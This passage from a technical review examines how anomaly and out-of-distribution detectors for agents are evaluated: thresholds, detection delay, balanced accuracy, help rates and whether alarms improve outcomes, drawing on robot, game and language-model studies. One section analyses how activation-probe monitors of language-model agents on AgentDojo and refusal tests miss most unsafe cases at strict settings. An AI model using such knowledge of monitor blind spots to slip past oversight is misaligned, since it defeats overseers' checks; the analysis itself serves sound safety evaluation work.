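| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 163.1 | 0.0 | 303.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 0.0 | 293.5 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 0.2 | 282.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 0.0 | 266.6 |
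| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 153.9 | 334.0 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 5.6 | 314.3 |

PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest delay before its first alarm. Even Lyapunov divergence, which barely beat chance, had a shorter delay. On dynamics scaling, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and first raised an alarm after 297 steps. Time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, and first raised an alarm after 27 steps. On action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM had the highest AUROC of any detector but raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

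The reason is PEDM's threshold, which was the highest score of any held-out clean transition, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores. A single odd moment, such as a hard touchdown, can therefore set PEDM's threshold for every flight. Collecting more clean data makes a percentile more stable, but it can only raise a maximum, which makes PEDM's alarm slower.

Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises them by 1.62, which gives an AUROC of 0.874. About 49% of faulty steps exceed a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, but only 3% exceed one set at the highest of 3,000 independent clean scores, which is typically about 3.5. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds. PEDM's real delays are longer than a 3% chance of detection per step would produce, probably because prediction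 errors include a few extreme values.

A maximum is still a defensible threshold for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. But the table compares PEDM at this strict setting with other detectors at looser ones, so the delays don't show which detector would be fastest at the same false-alarm rate.

In the fifteen-detector follow-up, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile and measured a mean delay of 12.5 steps. The follow-up also used six environments instead of one, newly trained policies, different severities and only four of the nine faults. The choice of faults can't explain the whole difference, because PEDM took at least 115 steps on each of the nine faults in the benchmark. Longer episodes can't explain it either, since a missed fault adds more to the average delay when more steps remain. The threshold is the most likely main cause, but measuring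 its contribution would require testing both thresholds on the same flights.

### Counting the delay

With onset at step $t^*$ and a threshold $h$, the detection delay is

$$D = \min\{t \ge t^* : S_t \ge h\} - t^* .$$

An alarm at the onset step has a delay of zero. If no alarm comes, the formula gives no value, so the evaluator has to decide what to record. Mittag and colleagues record the number of steps left in the episode. Statisticians call such a value right-censored, because the true delay is at least that long.

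The way misses are counted can dominate the mean delay. Suppose a detector raises an alarm 10 steps after onset in five lander flights and misses the fault in five others. Counting each miss as 334 steps, the number left after onset, gives a mean delay of 172, which is far from the delay in any of the flights. Leaving the misses out, as in FIPER's times to alarm, gives a mean of 10, which doesn't reflect the five missed faults. The mean that includes misses also depends on the time limit. With 667 steps left after onset, it would be about 339 for the same detector.

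Crashes cause another problem if the evaluator records the last step of each missed flight as its detection time. A fault that destroys the lander in 30 steps without an alarm then counts as a faster detection than a fault that the detector catches after 40 steps. Reporting the share of flights with an alarm within 10, 50 and 100 steps of onset is clearer, because a miss then counts as a miss at every limit.

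The formula also counts an alarm as a detection if it was already on when the fault began. A detector stuck in the alarm state has a perfect delay of zero, so the delay can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate.

### What always or never raising an alarm would score

A quick way to test a metric is to compute it for two useless detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does. Plain accuracy fails this test because, if 5 of 100 rollouts end in failure, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

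Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, however common each is:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{detection rate} + 1 - \text{false-alarm rate}\bigr).$$

Both useless detectors score 0.5. So does a detector that picks rollouts at random, whatever its alarm rate.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, used balanced accuracy and a measure that rewards early alarms. Their policies plan a robot's actions by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, in directions that a network supplies. To score a situation, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same policy on the same data in different random orders, then measured how much the copies' directions differed across these steps, which they call velocity-field disagreement (VFD). They set the threshold using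 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot, and counted failures, not distribution shifts, as the positive cases.

VFD had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72, against 0.64 for the next best method, logpZO, which measures how unusual the robot's observations are. VFD raised false alarms on 19% of successful rollouts, and logpZO did so on 42%. If these averages cover the same tests, VFD detected about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. VFD's advantage would then come entirely from fewer false alarms, and an operator who cared mostly about missed failures might prefer logpZO. On the real robot, one of the two baselines that need no extra training had a balanced accuracy of about 0.43, which is below the 0.5 that always raising an alarm would score.

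The second measure, timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), gives more credit for detecting a failure earlier. VFD's average TWA was 0.60. In a simplified version invented for illustration, each detected failure scores $1 - \tau/T$, where $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and $T$ is the length of the rollout. Each success without an alarm scores 1, and every other rollout scores 0. The overall score is the mean of the average score on failures and the average score on successes.

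| Measure | Always raises an alarm | Never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 5% failures | 5% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time-weighted accuracy, invented version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean delay on the lander, misses counted as 334 | 0 | 334 |
| Mean delay, misses left out | 0 | undefined |

An alarm that is always on earns full credit for every failure but none for successes, so it would get a perfect score if the evaluator left out the successes. The time weighting can also undervalue a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures, raising the alarm 70% of the way through each rollout, and stays silent on 80% of successes. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80, but its time-weighted accuracy is 0.52, barely above that of an alarm that is always on. Whether this lower score is fair depends on whether the operator can still prevent the failure with 30% of the rollout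 left.

Delay is the easiest of these measures to game, because lowering the threshold never lengthens it and the measure does not penalize the extra false alarms.

### How soon a random alarm would come

Even a detector that ignores its input will eventually raise an alarm after the fault begins. Suppose it raises one at random with probability $p$ at each step, independently of all other steps. The chance that the first alarm comes exactly $d$ steps after onset is $(1-p)^d\,p$, so the mean delay is

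$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 5\%$, the usual rate with a 95th-percentile threshold, the mean delay before the first random alarm is 19 steps, and half of first alarms come within 13. These random alarms would come within 10 steps of onset in 43% of faulty flights, so a detector that does so in 60% beats chance by only 17 percentage points.

At nearly equal alarm rates on clean steps, the follow-up's fifteen detectors had mean delays from 11.1 to 225.3 steps, and only five were faster than the chance baseline of 19 steps. They were ACTI (11.1), a single network's prediction error (11.8), PEDM (12.5), a version of ACTI that also scores how unusual each state and action are (15.9), and STI (17.5). The density estimate (47.2) and Mahalanobis distance (53.1) were both slower than that baseline.

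That comparison is too harsh, because false alarms tend to come in clusters in practice. If 5% of clean steps raise an alarm but the alarms come in long runs, the gaps between runs must also be long, and a fault will usually begin in one of them. The next table gives the mean delay of a random detector on the lander. Every row uses the same 5% rate, the lengths of runs and gaps are random, and each miss counts as 334 steps.

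| Average length of a run of alarms | Mean delay | Flights with no alarm after onset |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 step (independent alarms) | 19 | 0% |
| 5 steps | 88 | 3% |
| 10 steps | 150 | 16% |
| 20 steps | 211 | 40% |

A detector that is no better than chance can have a mean delay of 19 steps or 211, depending only on how its false alarms cluster. A detector with a delay of 47 steps could be much better than chance if its false alarms usually last 10 steps.

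Missed episodes also lengthen the mean delay. Four of the follow-up's six environments have episodes of 1,000 steps, where a miss counts as a delay of about 667 steps. A detector that raised an alarm immediately in 93% of these episodes and missed the other 7% would have a mean delay of 47 steps, about the same as the density estimate's average. Most operators would prefer that detector to random alarms with a mean delay of 19 steps.

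The right baseline is therefore the detector's own clean behaviour. The evaluator takes the clean twin of each faulty rollout, starts counting at the step where the fault began in the other twin, and records the time to the first alarm. This time reflects clustering, drift and the time limit in the same way as the delay on the faulty rollout. The useful quantity is the difference

$$G(k) = \Pr(D_{\text{faulty}} \le k) - \Pr(D_{\text{clean}} \le k),$$

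the extra share of rollouts with an alarm within $k$ steps because of the fault. A detector that always or never raises an alarm scores 0 for every $k$, and so does one that responds only to the step number.

The follow-up's table of delays lists each detector's alarm rate on clean steps but not its delay on clean twins. All fifteen detectors passed the permutation test, so a delay above 19 steps doesn't mean that a detector carries no information. But the delays alone can't show how much sooner the alarms came because of the faults.

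The same caution applies to the lander benchmark. Its fastest detector for action-conditioned dynamics was CUSUM, with a mean delay of 146 steps and an AUROC of 0.470. For delayed observations, the fastest detector used time-series features, with a mean delay of 73 steps and an AUROC of 0.533. Both AUROCs are close to the chance level of 0.5, so many of these alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after onset.

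False alarms before onset also matter if an alarm stops the agent. With independent false alarms on 5% of steps, a lander has about a 0.02% chance of reaching step 166 without one. Nearly every flight would stop before its fault began, so a detection delay of 11 steps would rarely apply. To measure delay when alarms stop the flight, an evaluator needs to set the threshold by false alarms per flight, and should report how many flights reach the onset.

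### How smoothing trades speed for accuracy

Averaging the score over recent steps is a common way to reduce noise. It makes the alarm more reliable once a fault is well under way, but it can delay the alarm because the average just after onset still includes scores from before the fault.

Suppose clean scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises each by 1. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a single score detects 26% of faulty steps. The average of 20 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.22, so its threshold is 0.37 above the clean mean instead of 1.64. Once all 20 steps in the window are faulty, the average exceeds the threshold more than 99% of the time. After $k$ faulty steps, though, its expected value has risen by only $k/20$, so it doesn't pass the threshold until the eighth faulty step.

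Mittag and colleagues measured this trade-off for ACTI at the middle severity:

| Averaging window | AUROC | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.929 | 2.2 steps |
| 20 steps | 0.969 | 6.2 steps |

The longer window added 4.0 steps of delay (95% interval 3.3 to 4.9), which is minor if the agent has dozens of steps to react but serious if a robot arm is about to hit something. Mittag and colleagues suggest a window of 5 or 10 steps as a compromise. ACTI's overall mean of 11.1 steps, also with the 20-step window, is higher than 6.2 because it includes weaker faults.

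The comparison probably makes smoothing look slower than it is. Consecutive 20-step averages share 19 scores, so false alarms cluster and the first alarm on a clean twin tends to come later. Measured against that first clean alarm, a delay of 6.2 steps with smoothing could therefore be as early as a delay of 2.2 steps without it, or earlier. But the follow-up's faults all last until the end of the episode, which favours smoothing. If a fault lasts only 5 steps, a 20-step average never reflects more than a quarter of its effect.

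A delay measured in steps also leaves out computing time. In the follow-up, PEDM took a median of 222 microseconds to score a transition and ACTI took 1.7 microseconds, and either would be fast enough for most robots. DEXTER took about 4 milliseconds on the lander and 117 on Breakout. An agent that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step, so on Breakout DEXTER would fall further behind with every step. Its mean delay of 46 steps would then greatly understate the actual delay.

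Römer and colleagues faced the same trade-off on their real robot. Comparing four copies of the policy instead of two raised VFD's balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78, but increased the time to produce each plan from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the policy alone. A faster version, which evaluated the disagreement once on a single sample, took 1.2 times as long as the policy alone and reached 0.70.

### Why a high AUROC can go with no detections

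Gao's audit of language-model agents can help diagnose why an alarm fails, because its four tests fail in different ways. Its monitors are not OOD detectors and include probes trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they predict, so the results don't show how well any score responds to unfamiliar situations. But the thresholds came only from cases without that behaviour, much as an OOD threshold comes only from clean rollouts.

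On AgentDojo, where each case consists of ten attempts, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. These results are compatible, because if every unsafe attempt scored higher than exactly 92% of the safe ones, the AUROC would be 0.92 and a threshold at the 95th percentile would catch nothing. The AUROC also compares single attempts, whereas the threshold is based on the highest score among a case's safe attempts, which makes the threshold higher. Gao warns against interpreting the two numbers together. The main activation probe, for which both measurements are at the case level, had an AUROC of 0.803 and caught 2 of the 38 unsafe cases.

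The next table gives results on all four tests for the monitor that combines activations with predictions from the visible text. "Units" are the independent cases, all without the behaviour, that Gao used to set the threshold.

| Test | Units | AUROC | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
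| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The result in the bottom row comes from having too few calibration units, since certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29. A shortage can also reduce detection when there are still enough units to set a threshold. With 69 units, the rule had to place the 5% threshold for high-stakes requests at the highest calibration score. The false-alarm rate was then only 0.7%, and a lower threshold would probably have caught some of the missed requests.

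The refusal test had plenty of units, but the scores did not separate well enough in the tail, the region above nearly all the negative cases. Gao checked this with the activation probe by removing the safety margin for small samples, which raised detection at the 5% setting only from 72% to 75%. Moving more of the data into calibration didn't solve the problem either. Some requests in this test also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor's detection was almost as high on the 762 that did not, at 71% and 77% for the two settings.

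AgentDojo's excess false alarms at the 10% setting came from a mismatch between the calibration and test cases. The activation probe, with its threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, even allowing for random variation in the choice of calibration cases. The mismatch may be partly due to the two sets covering different user tasks.

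Detection at AgentDojo's 5% setting is poor mainly because the scores don't separate safe from unsafe units well, since 100 units were enough to set a threshold. Detection also depends on what counts as a unit. In a check Gao added after the test, the monitor that used only the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each case was a single attempt, but 2 of 38 when each was ten attempts. Gao treats the AgentDojo test as under-supported, so its detection rates are rough.

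An evaluator can check any detector for poor separation in the tail by finding the threshold that gives exactly the target false-alarm rate on the clean test data, then counting how many faults exceed it. If few do, better calibration won't help. This threshold is only for diagnosis, because it is chosen using the test data.

An evaluation should also report the false-alarm rate for each type of task. At AgentDojo's 5% setting, the text-only monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall, which is within the target. All the false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14%.

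## Measuring whether the alarms help the agent

An alarm is useful only if the response it triggers improves the outcome. The agent might hand control to a supervisor, switch to a simpler policy or stop, and any of these could improve a failing rollout or make a good one fail. The last test is to connect the alarm to its response, run the agent in the changed environment and count the successes.

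### Success plotted against help rate

Suppose one detector raises the agent's success rate from 40% to 70% and calls the supervisor on 10% of steps, while another raises it to 80% but calls the supervisor on 60%. The second may not be the better detector, because its help rate, the share of steps at which the agent hands over control or asks for help, is much higher. Lowering the alarm threshold raises the help rate of any detector, and at 100% the success rate is simply the supervisor's own.

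The evaluator runs each detector at many thresholds, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of one, and plots the success rate against the help rate measured in the same runs. Each curve goes from the success rate of the agent acting alone to that of the supervisor acting alone. If one detector's curve is higher at every help rate, that detector is better however the operator weighs success against help. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much help the operator can provide.

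The plot also needs a curve for an agent that asks at random, with the same probability at every step. This curve need not be a straight line. Suppose, for example, that the CoinRun agent jumps over the coin unless the supervisor acts on at least one of the five steps before the jump. Asking at random with probability $q$ would then succeed in $1-(1-q)^5$ of the levels, which is 41% at a help rate of 10% and 67% at 20%. A detector that reaches 50% success at a 20% help rate would be well above a straight line from 0% to 100% but worse than asking at random.

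If the supervisor had to act on all five steps, an agent that asked at random on 20% of steps would succeed in only 0.03% of levels. A detector whose alarms come in long runs would do much better, even if the runs started at random times. The evaluator can test whether the timing matters by adding a second random baseline that asks in runs as long as the detector's.

### The misplaced coin

Trinh and colleagues used this kind of plot for the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. They trained a second agent on levels where the coin could lie anywhere and used it as the supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the supervisor chose the action for one step. A run scored 10 points if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

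They tested five signals from the agent's action distribution: the highest probability, the highest logit (the network's raw output before conversion to a probability), the probability and the logit of the action it sampled, and the entropy. They set thresholds at percentiles of each signal's values, recorded at every step in the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help when its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile. With each of the five signals, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and the results did not differ significantly between signals.

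A threshold at the $p$-th percentile gave a help rate very close to $p$%. The caption of the plot showing this doesn't name the environment. If the plot covers the training levels, the match follows merely from the definition of a percentile. But the surrounding text is about requests in the test levels, so the plot probably covers those. If so, the signals crossed each threshold about as often in the test levels as in the training levels, which puts the ROC curve near the diagonal and suggests that the signals barely separate the two.

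This reading has two weaknesses. Most steps in a test level may be familiar, which would hide good separation on the rest. Help also changes which states the agent visits. If the supervisor leads the agent to the coin, the level ends before the agent reaches the far wall, where it would have asked for help repeatedly. An evaluator can avoid the second problem by first recording the alarms of an agent that gets no help.

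Trinh and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on observations from the training levels, either as raw images or as the agent's internal features. It clearly outperformed the action signals when trained on features, but only barely when trained on images.

Asking for help at random beat all five action signals and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests came throughout the level, including before the agent reached the coin, whereas most requests from the action signals came too late.

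#### How much better could the requests be?

To find out how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two "skylines" on the test levels, which a real system usually couldn't do. At each step, a skyline chooses between the agent's action and the supervisor's. One sees the image and the other the agent's internal features. Both far outperformed every other method, and they even outperformed the supervisor on the kind of levels it had trained on.

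The image-based skyline asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The feature-based skyline asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%). It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

This contrast is the main evidence for their explanation that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The explanation is plausible, since the agent could earn full reward in training by running right. But the evidence is indirect, because a skyline may not use all the information in the features. Training a small network to predict the coin's position from the features would test the explanation more directly.

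The explanation also can't account for all the results. The image-based Deep SVDD had the coin in its input but still did worse than the feature-based version. Trinh and colleagues suggest this may be because the coin covers so few pixels. And with the agent's features, the skyline did far better than Deep SVDD, so an agent can ask for help well without representing the coin. The skyline had learned from reward which requests were worthwhile in the test levels, whereas Deep SVDD had learned only what was common in training.

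The study covers one game and one training algorithm, PPO. That is too little to support its broader claim that PPO fails to capture whatever isn't immediately relevant to the reward.

### Putting a price on help

A curve of success against help rate leaves the price of help open. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, put the price into the reward. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "Yield and Request Control"), has 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. The reward at each step is

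$$r_t = R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\bar R\,x_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the expert acts and 0 if the agent does. $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step in the test environment, and $\alpha$ sets the price between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that hands everything to the expert earns about nothing.

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so $\bar R$ is 0.2. The agent earns 4 points alone and 8 points if the expert takes over on 20 of the 50 steps.

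| Strategy | Reward after paying for help | Average over all prices |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $4$ | 4 |
| Expert on 20 steps | $8 - 4\alpha$ | 6 |
| Expert on every step | $10 - 10\alpha$ | 5 |

Leaving everything to the expert is best when the penalty for help, $\alpha$, is below one third, and selective help is best above that. Danesh and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its curve of reward against $\alpha$, which they estimate from six values of $\alpha$. The area suits a benchmark, but the reward at a specific penalty is more useful to an operator who knows what that penalty is.

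### Choosing the threshold by simulated reward

Someone still has to choose one threshold before deployment, when neither the new environment nor the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulation, using the training environment in place of the new one, the trained agent in place of the expert, and a weakened agent in place of the one that needs help. The weakened agent gets less training, for example half as much in the mazes and games, or 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arms.

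For each action signal, the candidate thresholds are every tenth percentile of the weakened agent's scores in 64 rollouts. The weakened agent and its stand-in expert then run together at each candidate threshold, and the one with the highest average reward is kept.

Choosing a threshold by simulation, unlike setting it at a percentile, accounts for whether help is worth having. If help carries a large penalty or rescues few runs, the threshold with the highest reward will rarely trigger a request. The simulation also includes how help affects later states.

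The simulation assumes, however, that an agent in an unfamiliar situation behaves like an undertrained agent in a familiar one. An undertrained agent is often hesitant, but the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can be fully trained and confident. The simulation also doesn't change the environment, so Deep SVDD has little to detect except unusual states that the weakened agent reaches. A threshold that works in the simulation may not suit a real change in the images.

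The method also requires a rough estimate of how badly the trained agent will do in the new environment. Danesh and colleagues required the weakened agent's reward to be at most half the trained agent's reward in training and at most five times the trained agent's reward in the new environment. They left out several environments that did not meet these conditions, and found that the simulation worked poorly in many of them. The published results therefore come from environments where the simulation was at least roughly realistic.

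### How the detectors compared with an oracle

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, including five action signals, Deep SVDD with various inputs, asking at random, and an oracle. The oracle learned when to ask by training in the test environment with the expert present, as the skylines in CoinRun did.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking, with the probability of asking chosen by simulation, was among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated ones in several environments. Action signals beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks.

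The comparison with Deep SVDD needs checking against the code. In the main text, the agent hands over control when an observation is far from the familiar ones, but in the appendix, it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code follows the appendix and the score rises with distance, the agent using Deep SVDD handed over control in the most familiar situations. Danesh and colleagues also used the software's default settings for Deep SVDD.

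In three environments, some detectors came close to the oracle. In one of them, a maze with lava, Deep SVDD using the agent's features and action probabilities was among the best detectors. The gaps were larger in the five robot tasks. The smallest was in packing pairs of objects into boxes, where the best detector scored 0.73 and the worst version of the oracle scored 0.83.

To test whether poor thresholds caused the gap, Danesh and colleagues chose them again using the real test environment and expert. This made little difference in most environments, with CoinRun an exception. Replacing the detectors with the oracle's learned strategies gave large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. So the main limitation was the rule of asking the expert whenever one score crosses a threshold, which better calibration would not have fixed.

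This is better evidence for simulated validation than the paper's headline result, that methods using it came first in 14 of 19 environments. The paper lists 16 methods besides the oracle, and 13 of them used simulated validation. If all 16 had been equally good, those 13 would have come first in about 15 environments by chance.

### The shift that help causes

Danesh and colleagues point out that the expert also adds a distribution shift. The agent trained alone, so it has never had to continue from a position the expert chose. Suppose a supervisor takes over the lander, flies it in a wide arc around an obstacle and hands it back. The lander is now somewhere the policy never flew in training, so a detector based on states may immediately raise another alarm, and the agent may ask for help again because of the intervention.

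A false-alarm rate measured on the agent's solo flights doesn't cover the situations the agent faces after the supervisor hands back control. To measure their effect, the evaluator can have the supervisor take over at random times in familiar conditions, then count alarms after each handover. If alarms are much more common then than in solo flights, some of the help rate in the changed environment is probably due to the supervisor.

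### Calibrating to equal performance in familiar conditions

Two detectors with the same false-alarm rate can reduce the agent's performance by different amounts. One detector's false alarms might come while the lander is drifting harmlessly, and another's just before touchdown, when a change of control is risky. An alternative to matching false-alarm rates is to set each detector's threshold so that the agent performs equally well in familiar conditions, then compare its performance in unfamiliar ones.

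This approach goes back to Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a learned policy, Pensieve, that picks the picture quality of streaming video as network speed varies. When a detector judged the situation unfamiliar, the system switched to a simple rule based on how much video was already in the buffer. They tested three detectors:

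- a novelty detector that looks at recent network speeds;
- disagreement between five separately trained policies;
- disagreement between five networks that each predict one policy's future reward.

They set the thresholds for the two kinds of disagreement so that viewing quality in familiar conditions was the same as with the novelty detector. Six sets of network data gave 30 pairs in which the training and test data came from different sets. Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule on these pairs, and sometimes worse than picking the quality at random.

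All three detectors improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The detector based on disagreement between policies was the weakest, and its average was still below that of random picks. Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained policies can be good in different ways, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. Matching performance in those conditions requires a high threshold, which makes the detector miss real changes. The novelty detector had the best average and worst-case results, while the detector based on disagreement about future reward had the best single result.

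In familiar conditions, all three versions did worse than Pensieve alone, though still better than the simple rule. An operator can compare this loss caused by the alarm directly with the gain in unfamiliar conditions. The calibration requires a working fallback, and the thresholds have to change if the fallback changes.

### When the agent asks at every step

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, used a language model as the helper. Their agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. At each step, their method, ASK, runs the policy network 100 times with random parts switched off. It adds the average entropy of the 100 action distributions to a measure of how far they differ from their mean $\bar p$:

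$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}} = H(\bar p).$$

The two terms add up to the entropy of the average distribution, so ASK in effect uses another version of policy entropy. If this entropy exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the surroundings and the agent's suggested move, and can replace the move.

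On new maps of the same size as those in training, ASK did not meaningfully help the agent. The agent alone earned between 0.79 and 0.93 on average, depending on map size, and no helper added more than 0.01. One helper, a model with 3 billion parameters, lowered the average on the largest maps from 0.79 to 0.71.

The results on smaller maps look much better. An agent trained on 8×8 maps almost never reached the goal there alone. With the two largest language models it did:

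| Map size | Agent alone | With 32-billion model | With 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

But the help rate in these tests was 100% for every language model, so the threshold did not filter out any steps. Asking at every step without a detector would have given the same results. The gains show that the large models gave good advice. Four of the five smaller models stayed at or near zero with the same help rate.

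Monteiro and colleagues argue that the agent and the language model succeed only together, because language models alone did badly. But they report results for language models alone only on maps of the same size as in training. Running the large models alone on the smaller maps would show whether the agent's suggestions helped.

On 7×7 maps, five of the seven language models had a help rate of 0% on the maps used to choose thresholds and 100% on the test maps. Different hole positions are unlikely to cause such a jump, so the two sets of runs may have used different thresholds.

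### When separation and benefit come apart

Whether an alarm helps depends on the response as well as the detector. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, run an agent on the same tasks with and without alarms. Let $p$ be the share of tasks it fails without them. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes with alarms, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

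$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d ,$$

so alarms help only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

The detector's part becomes visible if we split both rates. If a share $D$ of failing runs and a share $A$ of successful runs raise an alarm, and the response rescues a share $\rho$ of the former and ruins a share $\kappa$ of the latter, then $r = D\rho$ and $d = A\kappa$. Here are two invented cases:

| | Useless detector, good supervisor | Good detector, harmful response |
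|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail without help ($p$) | 50% | 30% |
| Failing runs with an alarm ($D$) | 20% | 90% |
| Successful runs with an alarm ($A$) | 20% | 5% |
| Alarmed failures rescued ($\rho$) | 80% | 5% |
| Alarmed successes ruined ($\kappa$) | 5% | 60% |
| Change in success rate | +7.5 points | −0.75 points |

The useless detector helps because the supervisor is competent and the agent often needs help. Asking the supervisor at random would help just as much, as it did in CoinRun. The good detector hurts because the response to its alarms rarely rescues a failing run and often ruins a successful one. Even a perfect detector can't help if its alarm comes after the damage is done, or if the fallback is no better than the agent.

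Vasudev and colleagues found a real case of the second kind with language-model agents. Their detector, trained on labelled successes and failures, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. After an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's input. On a set of multi-step research questions, the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. On simulated household tasks, warnings raised the success rate of Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

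They suggest estimating $p$, $r$ and $d$ in a pilot with 50 tasks. In their household pilot, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so alarms would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and the full test confirmed a small gain. But the estimate of $d$ is rough because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run.

Chance also inflates both rates. A language-model agent can fail a task in one run and solve it in the next without any alarm, so running the unaided agent twice gives a useful baseline. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), on coding agents, recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts for a similar reason. A retry after an alarm might have worked just as well without a detector.

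In a simulator, an evaluator can also check whether each request for help was necessary by returning to the moment of the alarm and letting the agent continue alone. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) did this with a robot policy, π0.5, that can call another model, Astra, for help. From the states where it first called, the robot succeeded alone in 77.63% of trials. In one group of tasks, it called in 38% of episodes, although it could have succeeded alone from 95.79% of the states where it first called. The calls were still informative, since the robot always succeeded in episodes with no call and no action by Astra.

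One remedy is to use unfamiliarity to predict failure. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first scores how rare a robot's situation is among successful demonstrations. It then uses labelled successes and failures to convert the score into a probability that the robot will finish the task. Handing control to an expert when this probability was low improved success compared with no intervention.

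Predicting that a robot will fail is not enough to determine whether help would work. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) includes a baseline rule under which the robot asks for help only when its predicted progress without help is low and the predicted result of intervention is good. Such a rule needs data on what happens after help arrives, which a detector built only from clean rollouts doesn't have.
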